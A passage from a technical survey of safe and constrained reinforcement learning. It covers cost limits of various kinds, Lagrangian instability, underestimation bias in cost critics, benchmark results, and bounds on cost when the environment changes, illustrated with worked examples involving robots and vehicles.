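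Much of this depends on forbidding randomisation. Squandering adds 20 to the reward and 0.95 to the risk, or about 21 in reward per unit of risk, while the yacht adds 10 and 0.2, or 50 per unit. A player who may randomise does better to save after a win and buy the yacht after 64% of losses, which uses the whole risk limit and earns 17.75.

Randomisation doesn't always remove the problem. If the reward for squandering were 100 instead of 50, squandering would gain about 74 per unit of risk, and the optimal randomised policy would squander every win. The Lagrange multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state, so an action is worth taking if its gain in reward per unit of cost exceeds the multiplier, however bad the average outcome in that state.

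### When a rare state becomes common

Neither paper considers what happens if the odds change, so the following is an inference from the example. If the chance of winning is $q$, the plan to squander wins and save after losses has an expected cost of $0.2+0.8q$, which exceeds the limit once $q$ is above 1/8. If wins became as common as losses, the chance of going broke would be 0.6, twice the limit, with no change in the player's behaviour or in the consequences of any action. The randomised plan, by contrast, exceeds the limit if the chance of winning falls at all, though only to 0.33 at worst.

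States that the training environment almost never produces are an extreme case. If a robot reaches some state in one episode in a million and then incurs a cost of 100, its expected cost rises by only 0.0001, which gives training almost no signal to correct the behaviour. A neural network might still act sensibly in that state by generalising from similar ones, but this barely affects whether the policy meets the constraint. If the state becomes common in deployment, the expected cost could approach 100.

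One protection is to apply the limit from every state the robot reaches. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history the policy can produce. Their example is a robot that reaches a crowded area, where a low collision risk calculated at the start of its journey is no longer very reassuring. In the lottery, such a rule with a limit of 0.3 would let a winner squander 26% of the time and a loser buy the yacht half the time. This would lower the expected reward from 17.75 to 17.0, but it would keep the chance of going broke within 0.3 at any odds of winning. The overall chance is an average of the winner's and the loser's chances, and neither exceeds 0.3. A change in the consequences of saving or spending could still push the chance above the limit.

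Gan and Mandal also show that this rule makes memory valuable. In their example, a process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and moves to $s_3$, where a risky action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from $s_1$ and 1 from $s_2$. A policy based only on the current state can never take the risky action, so its reward is 0. A policy with memory can take the action after starting in $s_2$. For policies without memory, even approximating the optimum is NP-hard. With memory, an algorithm can come within any chosen tolerance of the best reward and of the limits in polynomial time. Instead of storing every possible history, it carries forward a single target for future reward and cost.

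Enforcing a limit in every state can also make learning unstable if the policy must have one fixed action in each state. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a robot loses reward on every step. It can move towards a failure state, which ends the episode sooner, or away from it, and its chance of failing must not exceed 0.85. While the policy is to move away, the algorithm calculates the risk of one move towards failure as 0.82, because it assumes that the robot will move away afterwards. This is within the limit, so the algorithm switches to moving towards failure every time, which has a true risk of 0.89. That exceeds the limit, so it switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Their own algorithm adds recursive constraints to stop the oscillation.

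### Limits on probability, on the tail and on every moment

A stricter limit, the chance constraint, restricts how often an episode's cost can exceed a threshold, but not by how much. Suppose at least 99% of episodes must have a cost of no more than 1. The robot that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 meets this constraint, and would still meet it if its bad episodes had a cost of 10,000.

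Mestres and colleagues treat each episode as a pass or a fail and prove that sampled episodes are enough to estimate how a small change in the policy alters the pass rate. This makes chance constraints usable with methods like PPO. But when failures are rare, the episodes provide little information for this estimate. At a failure rate of 1%, a thousand episodes contain about ten failures.

A tail limit accounts for severity by bounding the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes, for instance the worst 10%. For the test robot that average is 10, so the robot fails a limit of 1. But a tail limit doesn't cap the cost of any single episode, because CVaR is still an average, only over fewer episodes.

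The reward lost to a stricter cost limit depends heavily on whether the policy can keep track of its cost so far. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, calculate this loss for a ten-step problem in which higher income brings higher risk. Without a limit, the best policy has a reward of 25 and a cost of 25. With a limit of 15 on the average cost, the best reward is 15.00. If the limit applies to the worst half of episodes instead, a policy that uses only the current state earns 12.07, and one that also uses how its cost so far compares with the usual amount earns 14.40. If the limit applies to the worst tenth, they earn 9.40 and 13.93. The second policy can take risks after a low-cost start and hold back after a high-cost one, so under the worst-tenth limit it loses 7% of the 15.00 reward, while the first loses 37%.

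Tail limits can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose the average cost of the worst half of episodes may be at most 2, and a coin toss leads to one of two states. In one state the cost is always 2. In the other it is 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Each state meets the limit exactly, but before the toss the worst half of all episodes costs 2.5 on average, which exceeds the limit. Chow and Pavone give an example of this kind, and a stranger one with a limit on variance. In the second example, a decision-maker who wants low costs incurs a cost of 0 or 10 in the first step, with equal probability. Incurring 10 more in either case gives totals of 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is lower than that, the feasible plan deliberately offsets a lucky first step by incurring 20 after a cost of 0 and 10 after a cost of 10, so the total is always 20.

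In practice, whether a method can meet a tail limit depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraint on the navigation task PointGoal1. As they strengthened the penalties, reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost above about 130, over five times the limit. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth within the limit at high reward. One of these was ordinary Lagrangian training with a lower limit on average cost, though that result comes from single runs. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its tail when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are frequent. But at least one method succeeded on every running task and none succeeded on any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the results.

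*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) requires the accumulated cost to stay within the limit at every step, with certainty. For example, a vehicle travelling between two cities must never run out of fuel, with refuelling counted as a negative cost. The paper proves that policies optimal under an average or chance constraint can exceed this limit by an arbitrarily large amount. Training them against a smaller limit doesn't reliably help, because the resulting policy may stay within the original limit but earn arbitrarily little reward.

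The best policy under this rule doesn't need to randomise, but it must keep track of the cost so far. Finding it is NP-hard, because the problem of packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of fixed capacity is a special case. With two or more separate limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. Efficient algorithms exist when costs need only a few digits, or when the policy may slightly exceed the limit.

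The best achievable reward can also change abruptly when a cost changes slightly. Suppose a vehicle has a 50-litre tank and its fastest route uses exactly 50 litres. If the route's fuel use rises to 50.1 litres, the vehicle can no longer take it. Under a limit on average cost, the vehicle could still take the route, but slightly less often.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as areas where researchers require safety at every step, even during learning. A per-step limit prevents any single large violation, provided that a safe action is always available, but small costs can still add up. A robot allowed a cost of 0.1 per step can accumulate a cost of 100 over a thousand steps.

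### Peak cost under changed gravity

The peak cost of an episode is the largest cost on any one step. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) study limits on peak cost, first in a fixed environment and then across an uncertainty set. They show that the usual Lagrangian method can fail because a limit on peak cost can create a duality gap, whereas a limit on average total cost doesn't under Slater's condition.

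The example has two actions. One ends the episode with a reward of 4 and no cost. The other earns 8, costs 0.5 and lets the episode continue, with a discount factor of 0.9. The expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4. If the policy ends the episode with the same probability $p$ on each step, its expected peak cost is $(1-p)/2$, so $p$ must be at least 0.2 and the highest expected discounted reward is 25.7. The Lagrangian calculation gives 64.8, which no policy with a fixed $p$ can earn while meeting the limit.

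The gap arises because the policy has no memory. Once an episode has incurred a cost of 0.5, further steps at 0.5 don't raise its peak, so the robot has no reason to stop. A policy that chose at random at the start of each episode, and always continued in 80% of episodes, would earn $0.8\times 80+0.2\times 4=64.8$, with an expected peak of 0.4.

The constraint in this example limits only an averaged version of the peak, so under either policy the actual peak is 0.5, above the limit, in 80% of episodes. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the averaged version because the true peak is hard to evaluate, and they note that the two agree in the deterministic case. A limit of 0.4 on the true peak would rule out the costly action and leave a reward of 4.

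For the robust problem they drop the multiplier and minimise whichever is larger of two quantities:

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac{\ell(\pi)}{\beta},\ k(\pi)-b\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the discounted loss of reward and $k$ the expected peak cost, each in the worst environment of the uncertainty set, and $b$ is the limit. Training updates the policy to reduce the cost when it is well over the limit, and to improve the reward otherwise. If the loss per step lies between 0 and 1, the solution earns at least as much in the worst case as the best feasible policy, and exceeds the limit by at most $1/(\beta(1-\gamma))$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value $\beta=25$ from the paper's first experiment would allow an excess of 4 over a limit of 2, which is no real protection. The value $\beta=30{,}000$ from the second experiment would allow an excess of 0.003 over a limit of 0.1. Both figures assume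 an exact solution, and the paper leaves the convergence of the practical algorithm to future work.

The first experiment uses CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it moves too far from the centre. The robust method was trained with small random changes to gravity, at a noise level of 0.5, and tested at a level of 2.0. Its peak cost in the test was zero. A policy trained with the same objective under normal gravity also stayed within the limit, but a standard Lagrangian method did not. The second experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a cost for joint torques above 0.5. All the methods were safe during training. When gravity varied in the test, the robust method stayed below the limit of 0.1 and earned the most reward, although it had earned less than some of the other methods during training.

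These results support the approach, but the comparison favours it in several ways. In HalfCheetah, the robust policy was trained at a noise level of 2.0 and tested at only 1.5, so its training conditions were harsher than the test, while the other policies were trained only under normal gravity. The Lagrangian method in that experiment limited total cost rather than peak cost. The torque cost also depends only on the robot's actions, so gravity affects it only by changing which actions the policy chooses.

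### Where the average is the right measure

The main argument for the average constraint is that it is tractable. A linear program finds the optimum in a finite problem, and the best policy depends only on the current state. The stricter limits above lose at least some of these advantages.

The average is also the right quantity when costs add up across episodes. Energy use, which Gan and Mandal mention as one of the requirements that constrained MDPs address, adds up this way, and so does wear on machinery. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 episodes with the policy that costs 100 in one of every hundred episodes on average. The expected total is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. If the cost is a repair bill, the operator can plan for it and has little reason to give up reward for more even costs. Action $a$ in Haviv's example makes sense for the same reason. If half of a fleet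 ends up in chain 1 and uses more than its share, the other half has to use less.

Energy is only sometimes a cost of this kind. A company's electricity bill adds up over all its vehicles, but a vehicle with an empty tank cannot use the fuel left in another. The operator's forecast also assumes that episodes go wrong independently. If icy weather raises the chance of an expensive episode from 1% to 3% for the whole fleet, the expected total triples to 30,000, and running more episodes does not average out the increase.

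## How learning from limited data pushes a policy past the limit

The proofs so far treat a policy's expected cost as a known number, but a learning algorithm has only an estimate from a finite number of episodes. If it chooses a policy whose estimated cost equals the limit, and the estimate is unbiased, the true cost will be over the limit about half the time. The usual methods tend to do worse, because they favour policies whose costs they have underestimated, and because training with a Lagrange multiplier may never settle on a feasible policy. Both problems arise even if the environment never changes.

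### Choosing among noisy estimates

Suppose an engineer has twenty candidate policies for the delivery robot, saved at different points in training. Each has a true cost of 0.012 and the limit is 0.010, so none is feasible. The engineer doesn't know the true costs and estimates each one from about 3,000 test trips, which gives roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.002. A policy looks feasible if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which has a probability of 0.159. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the twenty looks feasible is

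$$1-(1-0.159)^{20}\approx 0.97.$$

On average, three of the twenty pass. Their estimated costs average about 0.009, which seems well below the limit, but their true cost is 20% above it.

Testing the chosen policy on another 3,000 trips would reveal the problem 84% of the time, because the new errors are unrelated to the choice. This check becomes less reliable if the engineer moves on to the next candidate whenever one fails. With sixteen times as many trips per policy, the chance that any of the twenty looks feasible falls below 0.1%. These calculations assume that the policies' errors are independent, which makes it more likely that at least one looks feasible. If all twenty estimates shared the same error, that chance would be only 16% with 3,000 trips per policy. Successive policies in a training run are similar, so their errors are probably correlated, but a long run also goes through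 far more than twenty policies.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A manager who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. If the true values are one unit apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 (corrected from 0.22 in Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction*).

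When the options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the manager chooses, but under a cost limit, a policy that costs even slightly more than estimated may be infeasible. The search for reward makes this error more likely in a tempting problem, where policies just over the limit can earn more than any policy within it. An algorithm that picks the highest reward among the policies that look feasible will therefore tend to pick an infeasible one.

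Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards the value expected before the test. Suppose the engineer knows that policies of this kind have costs averaging 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.002 from policy to policy. An estimate of 0.009 should then get the same weight as this prior average, so the adjusted estimate is 0.0105, which is over the limit. However, an engineer with a new robot may have no such prior knowledge.

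### Learned cost estimates that are too low

Deep reinforcement learning adds its own bias toward underestimating cost. The network that estimates future cost, called the cost critic, learns partly from its own predictions for the next state. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The lower of the two estimates is 9 in three cases out of four, so it averages 9.5. If the algorithm trains the critic as though the robot will take the action with the lower estimate, the error passes back to the preceding state, where another underestimate can add to it.

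Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that policies trained by gradient steps have the same problem. When such a policy is over the limit, it moves towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, even though it never takes an explicit minimum. They compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, and found the estimates consistently too low in several environments for both CPO and a Lagrangian method with a damped multiplier.

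The bias can be worse for off-policy methods, which save data by reusing episodes gathered by earlier policies. The current policy may choose actions that those episodes barely cover. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that SAC-Lagrangian, a common off-policy method, severely underestimated costs and complied poorly with the limit. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the same risk of bias in learning from a fixed dataset, where the algorithm cannot try an action to measure its true cost.

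Errors in estimated cost do more harm than errors in estimated reward. If the reward critic overrates every action by the same amount, it still ranks the actions correctly, so the policy improves as it should. But the algorithm has to compare the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so a uniform error in that estimate can make an infeasible policy look feasible. As Wu and colleagues point out, it can also move the Lagrange multiplier in the wrong direction. If the true cost is 0.011, the estimate is 0.009, and the limit lies between them, the multiplier falls when it should rise. PPO-Lagrangian is less exposed to this error because it sets the multiplier from the measured cost of recent episodes and uses the critic only to update the policy.

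It is harder to establish how much of the observed violation comes from this bias. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) examines navigation tasks in which the robot rarely incurs a cost. The critics underestimated cost early in training, when the policies also exceeded the limit. The paper concludes that when costs are sparse, the bias is the major bottleneck, ahead of how the robot explores. The timing fits that conclusion, but policies perform poorly early in training anyway, so it is weak evidence on its own.

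Gao and colleagues come closer to a test, because they changed the critic's estimates. Their method stores states in which the robot incurred a cost, and adds a cost to new states that resemble them. It reduces the addition when the critic's estimates rise above the observed costs. The estimates moved close to the true values, and violations fell. Replacing the targeted addition with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. So it seems to matter where the estimates are raised, not only by how much. But the method also penalises the robot for returning to states like those in which it incurred a cost, which might reduce violations even with an unbiased critic.

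### A multiplier that never settles

Lagrangian training can produce an infeasible policy even when the costs are known exactly. The delivery robot has the same problem as the robot with two gaits. At the optimal Lagrange multiplier of 100, the direct route and the detour both score 6 on the penalised objective. The optimal mixture of the two therefore scores the same as a policy that always takes the direct route, which incurs four times the permitted cost.

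Suppose the algorithm finds the best policy for the current penalty per unit of cost, then changes that penalty by 100 times the excess of cost over the limit. Starting from a penalty of 99.5, training goes as follows.

| Round | Price | Best policy at that price | Cost | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | always direct | 0.04 | +3 |
| 2 | 102.5 | always detour | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 101.5 | always detour | 0 | −1 |
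| 4 | 100.5 | always detour | 0 | −1 |

The price is then back at 99.5 and the cycle repeats. Over four rounds the cost averages 0.01 and the reward averages 7, which matches the constrained optimum. But no single round produces the optimal policy, and an engineer who stops after the first round gets a robot that always takes the direct route. A smaller step size keeps the price closer to 100, but the rise is still three times the fall, so the policy still switches between the extremes.

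A neural network's swings are smoother than these because the network changes gradually, but they are still common. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* calls the instability a broadly recognised problem even with a single multiplier.

Many convergence theorems for Lagrangian methods apply to the average of the policies produced during training, while engineers usually deploy the last one. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes the classical guarantees as asymptotic or averaged. In a finite problem, an algorithm can average the policies' occupancy measures and compute a single policy from the result. For the delivery robot, that policy takes the direct route a quarter of the time. With neural networks, an engineer could save many policies and draw one at random at the start of each episode. The theorems don't justify averaging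 the networks' weights, because a network's behaviour isn't linear in its weights.

The way researchers add up violations can hide the oscillation. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if slack in one episode offsets a violation in another, a learner can swing above and below the limit with a total violation of zero. In the table, the excess of 0.03 in the first round is cancelled by slack of 0.01 in each of the other three. Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that avoiding a collision doesn't repair an earlier crash. They count only positive violations, which makes the total 0.03 for every four rounds.

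Several methods damp the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary multiplier update and the damped version by Stooke and colleagues are special cases of it. Wu and colleagues instead use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared distance from the limit. The effective price becomes

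$$\tilde\lambda=\max\{0,\ \lambda+\kappa\,(J_c-d)\},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. This price responds to the current cost at once, without waiting for $\lambda$ to catch up. For the delivery robot with $\lambda=100$ and $\kappa=10{,}000$, the objective for a policy that takes the direct route with probability $\alpha$ is

$$7-5000\,(0.04\alpha-0.01)^2.$$

The augmented objective has a single peak at $\alpha=0.25$, where it equals 7, while the policy that always takes the direct route scores only 2.5. Maximizing it therefore gives the right mixture. Wu and colleagues observed much smaller oscillations with this objective on two example tasks. However, the peak's location depends on the cost estimate, so a critic that underestimates cost puts the peak in the wrong place.

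### Pessimistic cost estimates

The direct remedy for underestimation is to assume that the cost is higher than the estimate. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics from different starting weights and use

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean}+k\times\text{standard deviation},$$

taken across the critics. Where data are scarce the critics disagree, and the estimate rises. Suppose the engineer with twenty policies adds two standard deviations to each estimate. A policy then passes only if its unadjusted estimate is 0.006 or less, and the chance that any of the twenty does so falls from 97% to 3%. The drawback is that a feasible policy with a true cost of 0.009 would also pass only 7% of the time. Wu and colleagues likewise found that pessimism improved compliance but could reduce reward. They use the augmented Lagrangian partly to limit this loss. A steadier policy gathers more data in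 the region that matters, so the critics come to agree there and the added cost shrinks.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, pessimism can support a proof about every policy the algorithm runs. Before 2021, the total violation of the best-known algorithms could grow with the square root of the number of episodes $K$, as could their regret (the total reward lost compared with always using the optimal policy). Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can, with high probability, avoid violations altogether if it starts with a known policy that satisfies the constraints with some slack.

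The algorithm runs this known policy until it has enough data to consider others. From then on, it calculates a pessimistic cost for each policy by adding a term that shrinks as data accumulate to every estimated one-step cost. It runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. The optimism makes it more likely to try actions it has little data on. The regret still grows only with $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithms, but the leading term of the bound is inversely proportional to the known policy's slack, so halving the slack doubles that term.

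The added term is very conservative. For an action tried $N$ times in a given state and step, it is $(1+HS)\sqrt{Z/N}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states and $Z$ a logarithmic factor. In a toy problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps, at 95% confidence over a billion episodes, the term stays above 0.1, a tenth of the maximum true cost of a step, until the robot has tried the action about 35 million times.

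Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove a weaker result for a learner that knows only that a policy with slack exists and how much slack it has. Their second algorithm trains against a stricter limit and relaxes it towards the real one as data accumulate. The total violation stays below a constant, however long the algorithm runs. Ignoring logarithms and fixed factors, that constant is at least $H^5S^3A/\zeta^2$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\zeta$ is the slack. For the toy problem with a slack of 1, this is 200 million. Since no episode can have a cost above 10, the bound allows violations in all of the first 20 million episodes.

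Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without some prior knowledge, no algorithm can satisfy the constraint in every episode and also keep its regret growing more slowly than the number of episodes. In the first episode the learner has no data, so any untested policy might violate the constraint. Their algorithm mixes a promising policy with the known safe one, so that the mixture stays within the limit even if the promising policy has the highest plausible cost. If the delivery robot's data show only that the direct route's risk is below 0.2, the robot can take that route on 5% of trips and stay within its limit of 0.01. Once more data lower that bound to 0.05, it can take the route on 20% of trips.

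*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the zero-violation guarantee to several rewards at once, and needs a known safe policy for the same reason. It suggests a cautious rule-based controller as the starting policy for a self-driving car. If that policy's cost is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it conservatively and still avoid violations. If the policy is unknown, the guarantee weakens to a constant bound on total violation. In all these results, "zero violation" refers to each policy's expected cost, not to single episodes.

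### How many episodes a strict guarantee needs

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compare two standards for the policy that an algorithm returns after training. Under relaxed feasibility, its reward may fall short of the optimum by $\varepsilon$ and its cost may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, the reward may fall short by $\varepsilon$ but the cost may not exceed the limit at all. Leaving out logarithms and fixed factors, their algorithm needs

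$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ episodes (relaxed)},\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ episodes (strict)},$$

where $\zeta$ is the largest slack that any policy has. The relaxed figure matches the known lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, so when small violations are acceptable, the constraint makes learning no harder. The strict figure is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$. With 100 steps per episode, that is 100 times as many episodes if the available slack is 10, and 10,000 times as many if it is 1.

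The concave curve of best reward against the cost limit helps explain this factor. If the cost estimate may be wrong by $e$, the algorithm has to train against a limit that is stricter by about $e$ to be sure of feasibility, which lowers the reward by about $e$ times the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier is the curve's slope at the limit. Because the curve is concave, this slope is no steeper than the average slope from the safest policy's cost up to the limit, which is at most $H/\zeta$ since an episode's reward is at most $H$. For the delivery robot, the average slope is $(7-6)/0.01=100$, which equals its actual multiplier. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$ in reward, the algorithm must therefore reduce $e$ to about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The number of episodes needed grows with the inverse square of the error, which gives the factor $H^2/\zeta^2$.

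Safety is thus hardest to guarantee in problems with little available slack. Liu, Li and Yang's guarantee also covers only the policy returned at the end. Their algorithm uses optimistic cost estimates while gathering data, so the policies it runs during that time can exceed the limit. Their theorems, like those from 2021, rely on counting visits to each state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous states and a neural network.

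### Violations measured in the training environment

PPO-Lagrangian dates from 2019, when OpenAI researchers published Safety Gym, an early standard set of navigation tasks. More recent results come from the 2026 benchmark CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method ten times on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with a cost limit of 25, and tested each policy on the task it had trained on. The table shows the results for five methods designed to meet a cost limit. PPO-PID is PPO-Lagrangian with a damped multiplier, P3O raises a penalty while the cost is too high, FOCOPS restricts the size of each policy update, and CRPO alternates between improving reward and reducing cost.

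| Method | Average cost not below the limit (of 24 tasks) | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | 4 | 32.5 |
| PPO-PID | 5 | 26.5 |
| P3O | 7 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | 10 | 36.3 |

The methods failed in 27 of 120 cases, but in 21 of these the average cost was no more than 10% above the limit. On the easiest version of the navigation task Point Goal, all five methods had average costs between 24.8 and 25.2, so a few tenths decided which counted as safe. We would expect results this close to the limit if trained policies use up nearly all of it. Each average also covers ten training runs, so even with a mean of 24.9, nearly half of the individual policies could be over the limit.

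PPO-Lagrangian's good record is partly due to policies that accomplished little. On the hardest version of Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot must walk on only some of its legs, it had a cost of 1.4 and a reward of zero. Some tasks were also easy to pass. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within the limit on the easiest versions of two of them. At the other extreme, PPO-Sauté exceeded the limit on 18 of the 24 tasks, with a cost of 480 on one of them. Its results depended heavily on one setting. On Point Goal, one value of that setting gave a cost of about 100, and another gave almost no cost but a slightly negative reward.

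Final costs also don't show how much an algorithm violated the constraint during training. On a running task with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all ended within the limit after exceeding it earlier. P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself. PPO-PID had smaller violations during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any, which is good evidence that damping the multiplier helps.

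A limit close to zero is harder to meet. Li and colleagues trained driving policies in a traffic simulator with a cost of 10 for a collision, for leaving the road or for a serious rule violation. The limit was 0.01, which allows about one such event in 1,000 episodes, ignoring discounting. They tested each policy in 2,000 episodes in the same simulator. At an intersection without traffic lights, a damped Lagrangian method that used only fresh data had 183 collisions and SAC-Lagrangian had 33. Li and colleagues' own method had 12 collisions and left the road twice, for a total of about seven times the permitted rate.

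Estimation error is only one possible reason for these results. Li and colleagues trained each method once, for the same number of steps, which favours methods that reuse old data. The limit may also have been impossible for any policy to meet. In an overtaking task, where other vehicles changed lanes instantly and without signalling, every method had at least 97 collisions. The method with 97 also ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 episodes.

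## Proofs about how far cost can rise in a changed environment

Training on more episodes in a simulator reduces a learner's estimation errors, but it cannot correct errors in the simulator itself. Suppose an engineer trains the delivery robot in a simulator where the direct route has a collision risk of 0.04, but the real risk is 0.06. The policy that is optimal in the simulator takes the direct route on a quarter of its trips, so its real cost is $0.25\times 0.06=0.015$, which is 50% over the limit of 0.01.

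A safety margin gives some protection. If the engineer trains against a limit of 0.007 instead of 0.01, the robot takes the direct route on only 17.5% of trips, earns 6.7 instead of 7, and stays feasible until the risk reaches $0.01/0.175\approx 0.057$. Staying feasible at a risk of 0.06 requires a margin of about 0.0033, which lowers the reward to 6.67.

How much protection a margin gives depends on what changes. With a margin of 0.003, the direct route's risk can rise by 43% before the robot exceeds its limit. But if the previously collision-free detour develops a risk of only 0.004, the cost rises by $0.825\times 0.004=0.0033$, which puts the robot over its limit. Other changes make the robot safer. If roadworks close the direct route on half of all days and the robot takes the detour instead, the cost of the original optimum falls from 0.01 to 0.005.

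### A bound for any change of a given size

To guarantee feasibility in advance, the engineer needs to know the most that a change of a given size can raise the cost. A common measure of size is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments assign to the same set of next states. Let $P$ be the training environment and $P'$ the changed one, and suppose they differ by at most $e$ in total variation for every state and action. Rewards, costs and starting states stay the same.

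Write $V'(s)$ for the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards in the changed environment. Replacing the transitions of $P$ by those of $P'$ one step at a time gives an exact formula for the change in cost:

$$J_c(\pi;P')-J_c(\pi;P)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[P'(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V'(s').$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the training environment. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, then $V'$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a probability of at most $e$ from the cheapest next state to the most expensive one can therefore add at most $e\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the inner sum. Since the shares $\rho_\pi$ add up to one,

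$$J_c(\pi;P')\le J_c(\pi;P)+\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}\,e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$ and $e=0.001$, the cost can rise by at most 9.9, on a scale where the highest possible cost is 100. That is nearly twice a cost limit of 5. Even a policy with zero cost in the simulator is guaranteed to stay within that limit only if $e$ is below about 0.0005, or one transition in 2,000.

Some environments come close to this bound. For example, a walking robot might never fall in the simulator, but in reality fall with probability 0.001 on each step and then lie on the ground for the rest of the episode, at a cost of 1 per step. Its expected discounted cost would be 9.0. So nobody can improve the bound much without assuming more about the environment.

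If the same robot gets up again after one step, its cost is only about 0.1, a hundredth of the bound. The bound has to allow for changes whose consequences never end, but the consequences of most stumbles do end. It also assumes that the change affects every state the policy visits. When the direct route's risk rises by 0.02, a bound of this kind for a single trip allows the cost to rise by 0.02, but it actually rises by 0.005 because the robot takes that route only one time in four. The exact formula accounts for this through $\rho_\pi$.

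### Measuring how far apart the next states are

Total variation is a poor measure for robots with continuous positions. If a simulator moves a robot forward by exactly 1 metre and the real robot moves 1.001 metres, the two never reach the same state, so their total variation is 1. The bound then allows a rise of 9,900, although the cost cannot exceed 100.

The Wasserstein distance handles this case better. It is the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 1 millimetre. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use it to bound the real cost of a policy trained by domain randomisation. If $\hat P_\xi$ is a simulator with physical parameters $\xi$, drawn at random, and $P^\star$ is the real environment, they prove that

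$$J_c(\pi;P^\star)\le \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J_c(\pi;\hat P_\xi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi,\xi}(s,a)\,D_W(s,a;\xi)\Big].$$

$D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and the real next state, and $\rho_{\pi,\xi}$ is the occupancy measure in the simulator. The constant $L_C$ limits how steeply the expected future cost varies between real states. If starting a metre closer to a wall raises a robot's expected future cost by at most 2, then $L_C=2$ per metre, and a simulator error of 1 millimetre on every step adds at most $99\times 2\times 0.001\approx 0.2$ to the cost.

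The bound assumes that the distance is finite for every simulator and that $L_C$ exists, which is the harder condition to meet. At the edge of a cliff, two states a millimetre apart can have future costs of 0 and 100, so $L_C$ is at least 100,000 per metre and the bound is again 9,900. If the distance between any two different states is defined as 1, $D_W$ becomes the total variation, $L_C$ is at most $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound reduces to the earlier one.

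An engineer cannot calculate the right-hand side because $L_C$ and $D_W$ both depend on the real environment. As and colleagues use the disagreement among the simulators instead, which is a sensible guide only if reality resembles the simulators. A margin based on the bound also makes fewer policies feasible, and the robot may stay away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

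### Small errors in linear programs

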